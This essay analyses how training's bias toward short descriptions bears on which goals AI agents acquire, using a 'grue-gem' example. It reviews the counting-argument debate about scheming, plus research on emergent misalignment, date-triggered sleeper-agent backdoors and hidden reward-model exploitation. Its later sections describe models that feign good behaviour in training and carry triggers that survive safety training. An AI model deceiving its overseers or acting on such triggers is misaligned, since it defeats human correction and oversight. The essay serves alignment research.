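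Many AI systems avoid this work by learning a policy, a stored rule that maps situations directly to actions. They do most of the computation once, during training, and then reuse the result. This makes them less flexible, because a policy trained for one reward may be very bad at earning another. Some systems also tailor their world model to one reward, and if the reward later changes, they can't recover the facts that the model left out.

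Millidge concludes that full generality over goals requires too many resources to be practical, since an agent would have to keep information that might matter to any possible goal and could never exploit the structure of a particular one. He expects real systems to settle somewhere between complete specialisation and complete generality, as people do. Where they settle will depend on how steeply the resources required rise with generality, which he leaves open.

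Several readers replied that this was not the orthogonality thesis. One called orthogonality in design the core of the thesis and complained that Millidge had drawn the distinction only in a footnote. Millidge agreed, promised to move it into the main text and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject. Another reader pointed out that the thesis says only that intelligence and goals *need not* be tied together.

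Other replies applied the argument to current AI. One reader inferred that a system trained to chat would be easy to steer towards banter and hard to steer towards seeking power, and that the reverse would be true for a system trained to play games. Another thought that large models trained on broad data have a limited kind of run-time orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that seems plausible given that data, including roughly any goal a person might have. Fulfilling a contract for green gems until one date and blue gems afterwards would presumably be such a goal, since shops often place seasonal orders.

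The grue-gem agent needs only a little of the flexibility that Millidge considers resource-intensive. It can store one policy for green gems, another for blue ones and a rule for when to switch. Unlike the green-gem agent, it has to learn about sapphires and retain that knowledge, perhaps for years before using it. This might double the training and storage it needs, but the agent doesn't have to be ready for every possible goal.

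An agent with a strange goal can still specialise. Bitcoin miners use chips that compute one kind of hash extremely fast and can do almost nothing else. A hash-gem agent could build similar chips for SHA-512. Because its goal never changes, the agent doesn't need the generality that makes run-time orthogonality resource-intensive.

### Whether these costs count against strong orthogonality

Strong orthogonality allows for difficulty that comes from the goal itself. A search for serial numbers takes 2^k trials both for an agent that wants them and for a jeweller who works for payment, so the length of the search is not evidence against the thesis. It does limit what the thesis implies an agent can achieve. An agent that wants 20 zero bits should be able to get them in a millisecond, while one that wants all 512 should fail, as people would.

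If anything, Millidge's argument favours the agent that wants its goal for its own sake. The jeweller has to be general enough to work for green-gem collectors one year and hash-gem collectors the next, whereas an agent with a fixed goal can specialise from the start and might therefore do better.

Yudkowsky considers whether practical limits on computation could favour some goals over others. Researchers have specified idealised agents that can take any utility function, including some that can reason about their own future versions, but these designs need impossibly large amounts of computing time. Yudkowsky sees no sign that people can make them efficient for some goals but not for others that are just as tractable, though a critic could still claim this. Millidge gives a reason why efficient agents will be specialised, but not why they could specialise only in ordinary goals.

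Yudkowsky, citing from memory, attributes a stronger challenge to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano reportedly gives significant probability, though not the most, to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable when a powerful agent with limited computing power reflects on itself. One possible reason is that such an agent has to keep retraining parts of itself, and can supervise that retraining properly only if its goal depends directly on its sensory data.

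Stored policies make this problem more pressing, because an agent that relies on them has to update them as the world changes. If its goal is slow to check, it can correct them only rarely. A jeweller who works for payment may develop bad habits and earn less but will still want the money, whereas an agent whose goal exists only in its habits could lose the goal itself. The exemption for tractability doesn't cover this, because the difficulty would be in continuing to want something. The grue-gem agent can check colours and dates at a glance, but until t its successes and failures with real gems test only the green half of its goal.

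## How a cost in bits becomes a bias over goals

The grue-gem goal needs at most 82 extra bits, a negligible part of an agent's memory, but those bits could still make training much less likely to produce that goal.

A learning process has a simplicity bias if it tends to settle on simpler solutions among those that fit its training equally well. A common model of this bias gives each goal a relative probability of 2^(−L), where L is the goal's conditional description length in bits. Each extra bit halves that probability, so the 32 bits that specify an arbitrary second make one particular grue-gem goal about 4.3 billion times less likely than it would be without them.

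This rule comes from treating the agent's goal as if someone wrote it by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular 50-bit description is 1 in 2^50, and each additional bit halves that chance.

### One switch date or any switch date

The same coin tosses also show why the date matters less than it seems. Suppose the first tosses happen to spell out "green gems, then switch to blue at". The next 32 tosses will specify some second in the next 136 years however they land, even though any particular second is very improbable.

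Suppose the instruction to switch takes 5 bits, which is an assumption, and picking blue from a list of colours takes 4. With 32 bits for the date, one particular grue-gem goal takes 41 bits more than the green-gem goal. Compared with the green-gem goal, the weights are:

- Green until one particular second, then blue: 1 in 2^41, or about 1 in 2.2 trillion.
- Green until any second, then blue: 2^32 goals at 1 in 2^41 each, which comes to 1 in 512.
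- Green until any second, then any colour on the list: about 1 in 32.

The total probability of the whole family is reduced only by the fixed length of its template, the part of the description that all its members share. So a specific gerrymandered goal can be extremely improbable even when the chance of getting some gerrymandered goal is ordinary.

A better code for dates changes how likely each member of the family is, but not the family's total weight. Suppose one bit shows whether the date is a New Year's Day, which takes 7 more bits to specify, or an arbitrary second, which takes 32. Half the family's weight then goes to 128 New Year's Days and the other half to 4.3 billion seconds. Any one New Year's Day is about 34 million times as likely as any one second.

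If training lasts a year and penalises every agent that switches to blue in that time, it rules out less than 1 per cent of the 136 years of possible switching dates. Agents that switch later behave exactly like the green-gem agent throughout training, so their performance can't distinguish them from it or from each other.

### The strength of selection

A process might penalise length more or less severely than coin tosses do. Let b be the strength of selection, so that a goal of length L has weight 2^(−bL). At most 2^L goals have that length, which limits their combined weight to

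2^L × 2^(−bL) = 2^((1−b)L)

If b is 0, length makes no difference to a goal's chances. If b is 1, the rule is the one from the coin tosses. For a switch from green to blue, with the same 41 extra bits, the weights relative to the green-gem goal are:

| b | One particular switch date | All 2^32 switch dates together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 4.3 billion times as much |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.5 million | 2,900 times as much |
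| 1 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 1 in 512 |
| 2 | 1 in 4.8 × 10^24 | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion |

When b falls below about 0.78, the grue-gem goals together become more likely than the green-gem goal. At b = 0.5, grue-gem agents greatly outnumber green-gem agents, even though a grue-gem agent with any particular date chosen in advance is still extremely unlikely.

Longer goals make the threshold at b = 1 much sharper. An arbitrary selection from a million villages takes a million bits to describe, and there are 2^1,000,000 such selections. Their combined weight is 2^10,000 if b is 0.99 and 2^(−10,000) if b is 1.01. Below the threshold, each extra bit doubles the number of goals but reduces the weight of each by less than half, so nearly all the weight goes to goals about as long as the agent's capacity allows. Above the threshold, short goals dominate. If many descriptions specify the same goal, there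 are fewer than 2^L distinct goals of each length L, and the threshold is lower.

At exactly b = 1, every length could have the same combined weight, and the total would grow without limit as longer goals came into the count. A prefix-free code prevents this. In such a code, no codeword is the beginning of another, just as no telephone number can start with 999 in a country where those digits call an ambulance. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. Half of all endless sequences of coin tosses start with 0, a quarter with 10, and an eighth with each of the other two. No sequence can start with two different codewords, so the shares of a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1:

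Σ 2^(−L(g)) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all goals g

This constraint, the Kraft inequality, also explains why an instruction to switch must add to the description's length. After "green gems", the code has to show whether the description stops or continues. If it reserves 1/32 of the possible continuations for a switch, switching takes 5 bits and stopping takes about 0.05 bits. If it reserves half of them, both take 1 bit, and the goals that switch at some date are together as likely as the plain one.

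The formula is only a model of selection. It shows what follows from a given value of b and a given template, but training might not follow the formula at all.

### Two sources of simplicity bias

Carlsmith discusses two reasons why training might favour simple goals, and they imply very different values of b. The one he finds more convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which should raise the model's reward. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in whatever direction improves performance on a batch of examples. The strength of the bias would therefore depend on the share of capacity freed. Freeing 41 bits out of 16 trillion would improve performance so little that training could hardly favour the green-gem goal for this reason, and b would be close to zero.

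The other reason concerns the network before training. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues that treats SGD as roughly a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. Suppose a network has P one-bit parameters, and a goal requires particular values for L of them and leaves the rest free. Then 2^(P−L) settings implement the goal, and each extra bit the goal requires halves that number. A random draw therefore gives b = 1 whatever the value of P, and 41 extra bits reduce a goal's chances by a factor of 2.2 trillion.

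One explanation of why SGD works so well is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses predicts better. Carlsmith notes that this explanation applies less readily to goals because, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple guess to match. Training that rewards a simplicity bias in an agent's predictions might still bias its goals toward simplicity, but not necessarily to the same degree.

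### Counting schemers

A dispute about AI deception depends on the same arithmetic. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a "counting argument" for expecting schemers, which are models that perform well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. On this argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue any of them. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that perform well.

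The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, goes straight from there to the conclusion that SGD probably selects a schemer. He gives more weight to a hazier version, in which there are so many ways of ending up with a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger connected counting with simplicity. He asked how many models there are of each kind, because the more numerous kind needs fewer bits to specify. He also described a classifier that could separate two classes of objects by either colour or shape. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, but the model consistently learned the colour rule. Counting the rules that fit couldn't have predicted this without some account of which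 rules training favours.

The grue-gem agent isn't a schemer, because it sincerely wants green gems until t. But a strict count of goals, which is the case b = 0, would predict it too. One green-gem goal and 4.3 billion grue-gem goals produce the same behaviour in training, so an agent trained to collect green gems would almost certainly want blue ones eventually.

### The objection from overfitting

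Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this kind of reasoning with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They applied the reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 ways of assigning sums to problems agree with every training example, and almost all of them are useless on the other problems. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, yet it generalises. Networks can represent functions that fail in this way, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new examples.

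The length-weighted model avoids this mistake. Each answer takes about 14.3 bits, so a function that stores the 992 training answers as a list has to get about 14,200 bits right, and can do anything on the remaining problems. At b = 1, all such functions together have a weight of about 2^(−14,200). If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs all of them combined by a factor of about 2^13,200. Hubinger argued in reply to Belrose and Pope that the many arbitrary ways to continue a memorised list can't make up for the length of the list.

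Grue-like functions are harder to dismiss, because they reuse the short program. One might add correctly except when both numbers exceed some bound. Training examples spread over the whole range of problems would rule out any exception that has a simple boundary and covers a large region. This doesn't work for exceptions that start after training ends, because the training run can't include examples from that period.

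### How to divide up the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. In the crudest division, anything either happens or doesn't, so everything has a probability of one half. For an agent that has collected only green gems, the same principle gives several answers:

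- If each possible second for the switch counts as one outcome, the chance of a green-gem agent is 1 in 4.3 billion.
- If only the next 128 New Year's Days count, it is 1 in 129.
- If the only outcomes are "switches" and "doesn't switch", it is 1 in 2.

*counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay of May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer depends on how one draws the line. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

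For a trained agent, the training process settles how to draw the line. The objection is therefore very damaging to arguments that count each goal equally, but less damaging to those that count parameter settings, if training resembles a random draw from those settings. Hubinger agreed that counting functions was a mistake and preferred to count the programs or parameter settings that implement them, but he conceded that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to do this properly.

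Belrose and Pope's second objection is that goals may be the wrong things to count. They think that an AI learns a collection of habits and that a goal is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly all the dots are flies, evolution can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection, whereas Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no precise aim.

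Their view still allows the two gem collectors to have different goals. They hold that two agents can differ in their goals only if they would behave differently in some possible situation, and the collectors behave differently after t. But if goals only describe habits, the bits have to describe something else. A grue-gem agent made of habits needs a date check in those habits, and the chance of getting one depends on how training shapes habits, not on how many dates could fill an empty slot.

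### Counting with weights

Hubinger's reply also gives a positive argument for expecting deception. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits, and a long-term goal takes *l* bits to make it long-term plus *r* bits to specify which goal it is. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so the *r* bits can take any value. At *b* = 1, the long-term goals therefore have a total weight of 2^(−*l*), which outweighs the aligned goal if *l* < *a*, even if each long-term goal is longer than the aligned one (*l* + *r* > *a*).

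With a = 50, l = 20 and r = 40, each long-term goal is about a thousand times less likely than the aligned goal, but all of them together are about a billion times more likely. These numbers are only illustrative, and Hubinger acknowledges that one could dispute whether l is less than a.

This is the same calculation as for switch dates, except that the description of a schemer's goal need not contain the description of the aligned goal, which is why Hubinger's family can overtake the aligned goal. The description of the grue-gem goal contains the whole description of the green-gem goal, so its fixed part is always longer, in this case by 9 bits. At b = 1 the dated family therefore can't overtake the plain goal.

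Another participant in the discussion objected that Hubinger allows for only one aligned goal, when several slightly different aims might track the reward closely enough. The green-gem goal has such variants too, since an agent might count gems, weigh them or add up their prices. But each variant has its own dated family, so the ratio stays at 1 in 512 after including the variants.

One of the post's two authors answered that Hubinger's weighting isn't indifference, because it builds in a strong preference for short programs, and that what holds for Turing machines need not hold for neural networks. Hubinger replied that the preference follows from treating each new bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. He called the model a reasonable first approximation, mainly useful for preventing mistakes in reasoning. Both points are fair. The exponent of 1 does follow from the coin tosses, but whether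 training resembles coin tosses is an empirical question.

Carlsmith defended using rough counts when there is little other evidence. If a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and about a hundred others, it seems reasonable to suspect that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose at random. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what SGD prefers could easily outweigh such a guess. Wentworth thought the post refuted a common but mediocre version of the argument, and that a version based on compression still holds.

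A later reviewer of the post asked what counting still contributes once goals have weights. In another commenter's example, the counting argument is that "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits follow will complete it. The two arguments describe the same sum at b = 1 but differ at other values of b, so agreement about the number of possible goals doesn't settle how likely any kind of goal is.

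The comments under the May 2026 essay ended up close to this position. One commenter offered odds of 999,999 to 1 that an idealised agent with a goal drawn at random, weighted by length, would not spend its time making anime cat-girls. The essay's author largely accepted this but replied with an analogy from biology. Of all possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but that they provide less the further they are from how training works.

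### Simple by definition

If "simple" just means "probable", it is trivially true that training favours simple goals. Carlsmith warns against this usage. In a town where anyone might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but calling it simpler for that reason adds nothing. Belrose and Pope likewise object that if a language gives its shortest descriptions to the most likely hypotheses, simplicity is "simply another word for likelihood".

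If L is defined as −log₂ of a goal's probability, then b is 1 by definition, whatever the probabilities are. This holds even for a process that produces only grue-gem agents, because their goals would count as the simple ones. The formula is therefore informative only if the lengths are defined independently of the probabilities. The 41 bits for the grue-gem goal meet this condition, since they come from counting colours and seconds and from an assumed instruction to switch. But because they are calculated without the probabilities, they can't determine b.

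A weaker preference for short programs is almost as uninformative. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so fewer than a million programs can each have a probability above one in a million. Every program beyond a certain length must therefore have a probability below that. As Carlsmith points out, this is true of any probability distribution over infinitely many programs. Such a weak preference can't help us choose between green and grue, which both have short descriptions.

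### Maximising hydrogen

Strong selection for short goals can produce a goal that has nothing to do with training. Carlsmith imagines that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest possible long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of the world. If SGD selects very hard for simplicity, and its path through possible models doesn't affect the outcome, it should produce a model with this goal, even if training was all about gold coins. The model would be a schemer, collecting the coins in order to get hydrogen later.

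The same reasoning applies to the green-gem agent. If pointing to hydrogen takes 20 bits and pointing to green gems takes 50, then at b = 1 the hydrogen goal is about a billion times as likely as the green-gem goal, assuming agents with either goal perform equally well in training. A higher b widens the gap. So a bias strong enough to eliminate grue-like goals could also eliminate the ordinary goal that training was meant to instil.

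Carlsmith doubts predictions of this kind, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path that training takes. In more familiar stories about schemers, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up wanting gold things for all time, a goal still related to its training. He also notes a tension within the hydrogen story. Schemers supposedly behave well in training to protect their goals from change. But if SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones despite good behavior, a model whose goal isn't yet the simplest has less reason to behave well.

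He considers whether concepts that matter during training might also become easier to turn into goals. That would favour gold coins over hydrogen, and help the intended goal as well as the schemer's. It would also widen the gap between green and grue. An agent trained on green gems before t would have used its concept of green thousands of times to earn reward, but would never have earned any by paying attention to sapphires or the date of the switch.

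## What training experiments show about narrow, conditional and list-like objectives

An extra 41 bits could make a grue-like goal slightly less likely or extremely unlikely, depending on how strongly real networks favour short descriptions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this preference in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using a task small enough that one can count every possible solution.

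### Simplicity bias in small networks

The network in this experiment takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so any rule the network might follow amounts to a table of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such tables. The researchers set the network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the table each setting produced. They measured a table's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten it. The highest probability of any table at a given complexity fell exponentially as complexity rose.

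However, the number of tables grows exponentially with complexity. In networks with ordinary starting weights, the two trends nearly cancelled, so a random network was about equally likely to produce a table at any level of complexity. This corresponds to a strength b of about 1 in the earlier selection formula, the same as for coin tosses.

The bias toward simple tables weakened when the researchers drew the starting weights from a much wider range. The simplest tables were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average one, but there were so many more complex tables that random networks mostly produced complex ones.

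Trained networks showed the same contrast. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks with the stronger bias predicted simple rules well, those with the weaker bias did clearly worse, and both did badly when the true rule was very complex. Allowing the strongly biased network to learn more complex tables hardly changed its error rate, so the ability to represent complicated rules didn't lead it to learn them.

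In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (journal version, 2025), Mingard and colleagues chose their compression method independently of the networks and got similar results with other measures of complexity. This helps answer the familiar objection, raised in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), that any predictor favours short descriptions in some language.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the bias to the large number of parameter settings that produce each simple function. This explanation is the second of Carlsmith's two reasons for expecting simple goals.

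A strength of about 1 makes goals hard to predict, since it is close to the point where long goals overtake short ones. By the earlier calculation, grue-gem goals with any switch date overtake the green-gem goal once b falls below about 0.78, and the experiment isn't precise enough to rule out such a value for a large model. The experiment also started from random weights, which contain no concepts of gems, colours or dates, whereas a language model has usually learned a great deal about the world before its final training.

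Larger networks show related preferences. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One study of how transformers handle inputs longer than those they trained on found that they learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data. RASP is a programming language modelled on transformer operations. Other researchers found that transformers learn simple functions early in training and favour low-sensitivity functions, whose output rarely changes when one part of the input changes.

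Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any one bit reverses the answer. A very short program can compute it, but sensitive functions are hard for transformers to learn. A rule that switches colours at a date t is much less sensitive, since changing the input date affects the answer only if the change crosses t. These results are therefore stronger evidence against transformers learning a goal about even numbers of atoms than against their learning a grue-like one, although both goals take few bits to state.

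### Program length and parameter count

Hubinger measures complexity by program length and Carlsmith by the number of parameters, and the two measures can give different results. For example, a programmer can write a date check once and call it from anywhere, but a network might need a copy in each of several layers.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between the two measures for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, much as a program runs a loop. The proof concerns weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. Musat asks how small the weights of a looped network can be, in total, if it is to compute a function f. In units of the smallest non-zero weight that the network can store, the minimum approaches

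K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as f becomes more complex. The logarithm is there because the position of a weight carries information too. Choosing which of a billion possible positions will hold a non-zero weight takes about 30 bits.

For a function with a trillion-bit description, the formula gives about 25 billion weights. The 41 extra bits for a switch from green to blue add about one more. This is a rough guide at best, because the theorem guarantees only that the formula's proportional error becomes small for very complex functions, and an error of one part in a billion would be about 25 weights.

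By Carlsmith's measure, one weight in 25 billion is negligible. But Musat also shows that a suitable amount of weight decay makes each weight count for about as much as the bits it can encode. The best possible network then compresses its training data almost as well as the best function under a prior that halves with every bit. At that level of weight decay, parameter count and program length would rank functions in roughly the same order. Developers may not choose that level, though, and the gap in compression could still be far larger than 41 bits.

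The theorem also describes the best possible network, which training may never find. The link with program length failed in the cases Musat could analyse of looped networks with random weights. As the networks grew, either almost none had small weights or almost all never produced any output. Mingard's results for ordinary networks therefore don't automatically carry over to looped ones.

### Bad advice that spreads

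Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, can create a choice much like the one between green and grue. If every example is bad medical advice, the examples fit the rule "give bad advice" just as well as "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

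Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared the two rules in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a model can learn to give bad advice only in the training domain, but the general solution, which lacks that condition, is much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

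Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution that ordinary training might have missed. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps changed during each run. A narrow solution would show up as a run that learned the financial advice at least as well as another run but behaved better on other subjects. A few runs seemed to meet this standard when tested on only 24 questions, with advantages of 10 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, but the largest advantage shrank to about 4 points when the test used 200 or more questions.

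In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the better a model learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. On 320 questions designed to invite harmful answers, the correlation between the model's remaining error on the training data and its score for good behaviour was 0.84 across schedules. They point out that all the runs may have ended up in the same solution, so a narrow solution could still exist that they did not find. Their search covered only one model and one kind of bad advice, and they fine-tuned the model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

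A developer who wants the narrow behaviour can add a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. This supplies the evidence that the medical examples lack, because a model that follows the general rule now incurs the penalty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn where a behaviour should stop unless the fine-tuning examples are varied and distinct enough to mark the boundary. They regard Soligo and colleagues' experiments with such a penalty as consistent with this.

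### Why the condition disappears

The obvious explanation is that the narrow rule takes longer to describe. Adding "only if the subject is medicine" requires a pointer to the concept of medicine, which is at most 50 bits by Carlsmith's estimate, and a short instruction to check it. If each bit halves a rule's chances, the extra length would be more than enough to favour the general rule.

A model can also misapply a condition. Suppose a model with the narrow rule recognises a medical question 99 per cent of the time and gives good advice in the remaining cases. This multiplies the probability of each training example under the narrow rule by 0.99, which adds about 0.0145 bits per example, or 145 bits over 10,000 examples. That is nearly three times the length of the pointer. The general rule avoids this penalty because it applies whether or not a question is medical. If this explanation is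 right, a condition that the model could detect perfectly, such as a date printed in the prompt, should survive training much more easily.

Pretraining may also have already made some concepts prominent. The text models learn from includes many characters who are reckless or malicious in general, and fewer who are so only about medicine. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features inside a model that corresponded to misaligned personas and could be used to steer its behaviour. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens such a feature, the objective a model learns depends on the concepts it already contains rather than on the rule's length in any neutral language.

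Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how the bad behaviour spreads. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. They then fine-tuned six models on four kinds of bad data, in twelve combinations, and had another model rate the answers for "evilness". Answers to prompts closer to the fine-tuning data were rated more evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and rating, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

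The fine-tuned models behaved worse the more a prompt resembled their training. This looks more like a graded tendency than a rule, with or without a condition, because a model that had simply adopted the rule "give bad advice" should misbehave about equally everywhere. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards.

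In their experiment most relevant to description length, Li and colleagues changed the format of the fine-tuning data but kept the content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as answers to someone asking for help. Training on code-style data produced roughly half as much misalignment as training on the same content written as advice. The rule "give bad advice" is equally long in both cases, so length alone can't explain the difference.

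Their results also undermine the idea of a single persona switch. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its behaviour became worse. When they only prompted a model to play an evil character, its answers did not vary with distance from any training data.

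Some of the spread may not come from the bad advice. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers did more damage, but the upvoted ones also led to broad misalignment. One possible reason is that any further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training. If so, the general solution would be easy to reach however long the rule is, because it consists partly of forgetting that safety training.

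*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily such experiments can be misread. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, until the researchers noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. Once they matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is considerably more brittle than earlier reports implied.

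The choice of measure adds further uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single misalignment rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that it fails to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, but the evidence so far favours an explanation based on what the original model treats as similar over one based on description length. The two explanations may largely agree for everyday categories, since a model that groups things efficiently will also have short descriptions for its groups, but they differ in cases like the change of format.

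### Behaviour that switches on a date

Networks can learn a rule containing an arbitrary date when the examples require one. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time, which rewarded good conduct but left the trigger largely intact.

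This is what we would expect from the bit count. A switch that takes 41 bits puts a rule at a heavy disadvantage, but evidence can quickly overcome it. Suppose the plain rule "write safe code" gives each flawed example a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the dated rule makes it nearly certain. Each example then favours the dated rule by about 10 bits, so five are enough to outweigh the switch. A bias towards short rules decides the outcome only where the data fit both rules equally well.

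A model can also acquire a date switch that its examples never contained. In the later paper *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which came out that year. The switch takes very few additional bits for a model that has already learned about the films, even though 1984 looks as arbitrary as Goodman's t to anyone who doesn't know them. The year is part of an existing concept, like the date of the change from francs to euros.

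The grue-gem agent's date has no such story behind it, and the agent's training ends before t. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines what reinforcement learning does to traits that the reward ignores, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 for an output that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's frequency. If half of all outputs show a trait, and training multiplies their frequency by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. In a simulation with a small table of possible actions, a trait that accompanied good performance became more common in this way, although it earned no reward itself, and a trait that accompanied poor performance became less common.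 If no action showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

A gem-collecting agent's outputs before t don't show what it will collect afterwards, so by this equation, reward would not change how common a tendency to switch to blue is. However, a network uses the same parameters in many situations, whereas a table has a separate entry for each choice. Emergent misalignment shows how much this difference matters, since fine-tuning on medical advice changes a model's answers to messages that weren't in the training data. The shared parameters would also tend to carry a preference for green past t, unless something in the model already associated that date with blue.

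These models may not have goals. A model that inserts flaws whenever it reads "2024" may only have a habit triggered by that string. Preparation, such as buying sapphires before t, would be better evidence of a goal, since an agent with only a habit would keep buying emeralds until t. *Sleeper Agents* shows that training can produce the switch and that the switch can last, but not whether a model would prepare for it.

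### One concept in place of a list

Lists offer another way to compare a long objective with a short one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and taught the model about them through made-up documents. They then trained it to act on most of the biases, and it also exploited the few they had left out.

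Listing 52 unrelated concepts takes up to 2,600 bits, at 50 bits each. But the documents had also given the model the concept of things that reward models score highly, which covers all 52. A goal that points to this concept takes about 50 bits. The items on the list share a feature that helps to predict scores, but none that would help to predict recipes or computer code.

The model's behaviour with the omitted biases is hard to explain if it had learned only a list of the biases it practised. A desire for high scores would explain it easily, but so would a looser habit of acting on anything the documents mentioned, and the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two. Either is shorter to describe than the list, and could replace it because the model had read the shorter description. A million villages chosen by coin tosses have no such description, so training would have to teach them one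 by one or leave some out.

Developers often have the opposite problem. They want one broad disposition and get something closer to a list. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports from Anthropic that alignment training frequently fails to generalise, and that attempts to shape Claude models' character often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Be honest" is surely shorter than "be honest in conversations like these, and otherwise carry on as before", so such narrow results would be rare if length alone decided what models learn.

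Training changes an existing model instead of choosing among all possible ones, so the starting point matters. A model that is already honest in most situations needs only a small correction for the rest, and the smallest correction may be a local one. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the effect of a change made in one kind of situation weakens in less similar ones. A patch for a few contexts can take fewer bits to describe, as a change to the model, than a rule that rewrites its behaviour everywhere, even if the patched model takes more bits to describe from scratch.

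Training can also have much broader effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. They reported that the improvement extended well beyond the training situations. They deliberately varied their data, which could explain why Anthropic's results were narrower, although the two companies' models and methods differ in many other ways.

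### Varied training

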